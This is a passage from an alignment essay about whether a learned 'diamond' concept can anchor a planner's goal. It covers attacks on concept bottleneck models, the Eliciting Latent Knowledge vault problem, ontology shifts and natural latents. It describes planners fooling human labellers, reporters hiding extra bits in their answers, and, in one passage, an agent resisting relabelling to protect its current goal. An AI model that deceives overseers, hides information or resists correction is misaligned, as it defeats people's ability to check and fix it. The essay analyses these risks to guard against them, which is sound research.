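A planner would be trying to raise a value. This is closer to the introduction attack, which is meant to make a model detect absent concepts. On bird images, the attack added about a third as many concepts as the model had originally found, and more than 90% of the original ones remained. On digit images, it added more concepts than the joint model had originally found.

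Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, probably because the concepts pick up accidental correlations with the label. But sequential training was not always safer. When the attack was designed to disturb all the knee concepts at once, the sequential model's values moved by 1.06 on average, compared with 0.57 for the joint model.

At each step, the robust training method finds a small change to the image that makes the concept predictions worse, then trains the model to give the original concept labels for the altered image. The two-stage version trains only the encoder for the first half of training, then trains the label predictor as well. This version resisted erasure best, but on bird images it reduced the introduction of false concepts only from 31% to 23%.

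These figures cannot be read directly as a failure rate for c_diamond. The attackers limited themselves to invisible changes, and they succeeded more often when they allowed larger ones. A planner has no such limit, but it can only choose among outcomes that its actions would bring about, while an attacker can set every pixel separately.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to the planner's situation in *Interpretable but Fragile?* by using an image generator to make their changes. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The researchers either changed the latent vector slightly or flipped named concepts inside the generator, such as the colour of a wing. They then compared a bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on the resulting pictures.

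The bottleneck gave no general protection. Under random changes to bird pictures, it switched its predicted species more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of change, but only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under deliberate attacks, the bottleneck was more robust when the attacker moved the latent vector and less robust when the attacker changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks make models more robust.

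More concepts did not reliably help either. On a dataset of ten everyday classes with 27 concepts, flipping many concepts changed 9.29% of the bottleneck's predictions and 9.42% of the ordinary classifier's. With 36 concepts, it changed 3.11% and 2.65%. All these pictures came from a generator, and the measurements concern the predicted class, not whether a concept value was right.

They also calculated guarantees with a method called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the latent vector many times and takes the most common prediction. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common prediction and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No shift of the latent vector smaller than R can change the result, where

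$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here σ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.1 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.13. On the bird data, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger guaranteed radius. This type of guarantee covers only inputs close to a given one, and nothing restricts a planner to those inputs.

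Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, reports a much stronger defence, but it protects the step from concepts to label, a step that U(c_diamond) does not have. On 15 bird species, changing the prediction took a shift in concept values of 0.46 without the defence and over 4,200 with it. The model has 312 concept values between 0 and 1, so any two sets of values the encoder could output are at most about 17.7 apart, far less than 4,200.

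Robust classifiers give some reason for hope. If someone alters a picture of a cat step by step until an ordinary classifier labels it a dog, the picture usually still looks like a cat. With a robust classifier, it tends to end up looking like a dog. By analogy, a planner that maximised a robust c_diamond might produce things that look like diamonds. It might make only stones with a familiar cut, because the encoder does not classify a planet-sized lump of diamond as diamond, but it would still make a lot of diamond. The analogy fails if something can look like a diamond without being one.

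### Diamonds, or what people would call diamonds

The labels for c_diamond come from people, who can be fooled. *Eliciting latent knowledge* examines this problem using its vault example. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second part of the network, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal numbers to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Its answer to that question corresponds to c_diamond. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the right answer.

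At least two very different reporters would do well in that training. A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault. A human simulator instead uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

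The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ when a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. A planner that maximises the human simulator's answer can therefore score well by choosing plans that fool people.

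If some training labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes. A mild version of this happens in classifiers. Many CUB encoders learned to predict a species' voted attributes instead of the attributes shown in the photograph.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* considers several ways to favour the direct translator. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then supply the true labels. This would expose a reporter that imitates the people watching, but not one that reasons as well as any person could. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics nobody understands.

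Another idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's terms and people's. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two. The report describes penalties on computing time as more promising, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

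These arguments describe what could go wrong in the worst case. They don't show which reporter ordinary training would produce, and the authors say it isn't obvious. Classifier experiments can't show this either, because they nearly always use the human labels as ground truth.

Preventing leakage would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Let H be the label that people would give. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues pushes I(c_diamond; X | H) towards zero, so that the value of c_diamond carries no information about X beyond H. Suppose one vault holds a diamond and another holds a fake that people would label a diamond. H is the same for both, so the value cannot distinguish them. If the training data contain such fakes, the penalty removes the information that separates them from real diamonds, which the goal depends on.

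The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a 2022 contest for solutions to the reporter problem, contain a similar argument. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state until it held enough information to answer people's questions but too little to reproduce the video. The center replied that the most compact code might store only what a human simulator would conclude, since it could then discard everything that means nothing to people. The center was unsure whether a real system could compute such a code.

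### Forcing predictions through human answers

One of the prize-winning entries was in effect a concept bottleneck. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022), in *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, proposed making a model predict the rest of a video from the reporter's answers to questions in human language. Suppose the screen in front of the camera later tears and reveals an empty pedestal. A human simulator's answer, "the diamond is there", would lead to a bad prediction and a direct translator's answer to a good one, so training would favour the translator.

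The proposal has a familiar weakness, which is that the reporter can hide extra information in its answers. It could vary its wording without changing the meaning, or use questions to which people don't know the answer. By answering twenty such questions with an arbitrary yes or no, it can pass on twenty bits about something else. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalising long or unpredictable answers, though the penalty could make the system less capable.

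Limiting the wording of answers and requiring them to be consistent would make it harder to hide information in them, but the Alignment Research Center points out that some answers could still vary. For instance, an answer about the far side of the moon need not conflict with anything in the vault. Answers about tampering could also vary, because the video is not enough to determine them.

This puts the proposal in direct conflict with the idea of relieving the pressure on c_diamond with a side channel. When predictions have to pass through the named answers, training on those predictions rewards the reporter both for giving true answers and for encoding extra information in them. A side channel removes both incentives, so c_diamond is under less pressure to leak, but only the human labels train it to be accurate.

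### Which internal variable is the diamond?

Even if developers somehow ruled out the human simulator, so that the reporter always read its answers from the predictor's internal variables, the reporter would still need to find the right variable. In logic, an interpretation assigns something for each word to refer to, and a sentence is true under an interpretation if it holds for the things assigned. Sentences that are true under the right interpretation can also be true under many wrong ones.

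Suppose people have answered "is there a diamond?" for ten scenes, and the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables. If the variables were independent coin flips, about 1,000 of them would match all ten answers by chance. With 30 scenes, a chance match would be very unlikely. More labels can therefore rule out coincidences, but a reporter can also combine variables, which gives it many more candidates.

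More labels cannot rule out a variable that matches them systematically. If the predictor models the people who watch the camera, it may have a variable for whether those people believe there is a diamond. "Diamond" could refer to that variable, which would match every label, including the mistaken ones. The reporter would then read the variable accurately but misinterpret it as showing whether the diamond is there. This resembles the reasoning shortcuts found in classifiers.

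Developers could instead train the reporter on what interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, say each part of the predictor represents. That would reward the reporter for attending to the predictor's structure. But the researchers would first have to be able to work out what the parts represent, and the reporter would copy any systematic errors they made.

### When the world model changes

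Even a variable that tracks diamonds perfectly today could later stop tracking them. Arbital's article on ontology identification calls the task of reattaching a goal to a changed world model utility rebinding. Its example is an agent built by people who know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's goal counts carbon atoms, which its world model treats as basic objects, but the agent then finds evidence that atoms are made of smaller things.

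The agent could sensibly redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, but the original goal includes no rule for doing so. If the goal refers only to basic carbon atoms, every outcome in a nuclear universe has the same utility. The agent's choices then depend entirely on whatever small probability it still assigns to a universe of basic atoms.

Suppose that probability is one in a million. Plan A would make a billion diamonds if the universe is nuclear and none if it is atomic. Plan B would make one diamond if the universe is atomic and none if it is nuclear. Plan A's expected utility is zero and plan B's is one millionth, so the agent chooses plan B.

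A learned c_diamond could fail in a more ordinary way. The encoder computes its value from particular numbers in the world model. Suppose one of them represents hardness, and further training turns it into a measure of transparency. The formula for the goal has not changed, but glass now scores well. Arbital's article predicts that changes in how an agent represents diamonds will come long before any new physics. Most classifier experiments provide little evidence about this because the researchers train the models once and then freeze them.

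A fixed list of concepts provides names and an encoder that worked on the old world model, but no rule for attaching those names to a new one. If developers have kept the original labelled situations, they can run them through the new world model and refit the encoder. This should fix the problem in the hardness example, but it cannot settle distinctions that are missing from the original labels.

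Carbon-14, for example, has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, but Yudkowsky's definition counts it as carbon because it has six protons. A variable trained by people who had never heard of isotopes has no such definition, so its value for a carbon-14 diamond would depend on how the encoder happened to generalise.

Other cases depend on what people value. A surgical robot whose goal is a healthy dog might plan to replace every molecule in the dog's body with its mirror image. All the organs would work, but the dog could digest almost no food on Earth and would starve. The same change would not harm a diamond. People who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could not have included this difference in their labels.

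### Inspecting and relabelling

People could check the variable after every change and label new examples. Ye and colleagues found that repeated rounds of labelling helped an agent keep accurate concepts as its skill improved, and Delfosse and colleagues discovered by inspection that their Pong agent was ignoring the ball. A planner could also restrict itself to plans whose outcomes are clear cases of diamond, so people would not have to decide in advance whether every strange object counts as diamond.

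These measures would help most when changes are gradual and people can judge the results. But the agent may act between inspections, and people cannot correctly label situations that fool them. For example, the dog plan might look like a clear case of "healthy" to everyone who checks it. An agent that asks its programmers about doubtful cases also needs a variable for "programmer", which may need rebinding too.

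A capable agent might also resist relabelling if it predicts that relabelling will lower the value of glass, because the outcomes would be worse by its present goal. Classifiers provide no evidence about this, because they do not plan around their own retraining.

Inspection may require looking at more than the goal variable. In an online dialogue about ontology identification, Daniel C argues that a single neuron's activation has no meaning on its own, because its meaning depends partly on how the network computes it and how later parts use it. He proposes units that include this information. In the simplest version, a unit is a value and the function that produced it, and its meaning is the set of sensory inputs that would give that value. For c_diamond, that meaning would again be a set of camera images, although the goal is supposed to be about what is in the vault.

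Daniel C also suggests looking for information shared by all the likely theories that fit the observations so far. A concept that relies only on this shared information should survive a switch from one theory to another, as the concept of a strawberry survived the discovery of new particles. Alfred Harwood, another participant in the dialogue, doubts that people's concepts survive this way. People may instead keep an old model as a convenient tool, without finding the same concept in the new one. For example, someone carrying a chair may still use naive physics because it is quick, even after learning that the world is nothing like it.

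### Concepts that any good model would learn

The most optimistic answer is that some concepts are so useful for prediction that any good world model will contain them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this idea to goals, since a goal has something to refer to if an AI's model contains variables that match the ones people value.

Wentworth and Lorell give exact conditions for such a match. A latent variable is one that a model infers instead of observing. Suppose someone cuts a stone in half. Either half is enough to identify the material, and once the material is known, one half reveals nothing more about the other. The material is then a natural latent because each part of the data determines it and it accounts for everything the parts have in common.

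A short proof shows that it translates between models. Let Λ be the material in a person's model, and let M be any variable in the AI's model that makes the two halves independent once M is known. Λ can be worked out from either half alone. Given M, the two results are independent, but they are also always equal, which is possible only if they are constant. So knowing M determines Λ, which means that Λ is a function of M. The AI's model must therefore contain the information about the material, however strange its other variables are.

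Real data will meet these conditions only approximately. An earlier version of the theory also gave weaker guarantees, because it allowed a latent to be partly random even given the data. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved that whenever such a latent exists, so does one that the data fully determine.

The theorem gives some reason to hope that "diamond" can survive a change of world model better than an arbitrary category. It is less clear that "honest" or "healthy" meets the theorem's conditions. The proof also assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions from the same observations, which is false if the AI can exploit physics unknown to people. The theorem also doesn't identify the function or show that it is simple, so training on labels could still produce a human simulator.

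A planner's actions could also break the conditions. In natural stones, a sample from the surface and a sample from the core usually indicate the same material. If the encoder depends mainly on surfaces, a planner can raise c_diamond by coating glass with a thin layer of diamond. The surface and the core then indicate different materials, so the material is no longer a natural latent of the coated stones.
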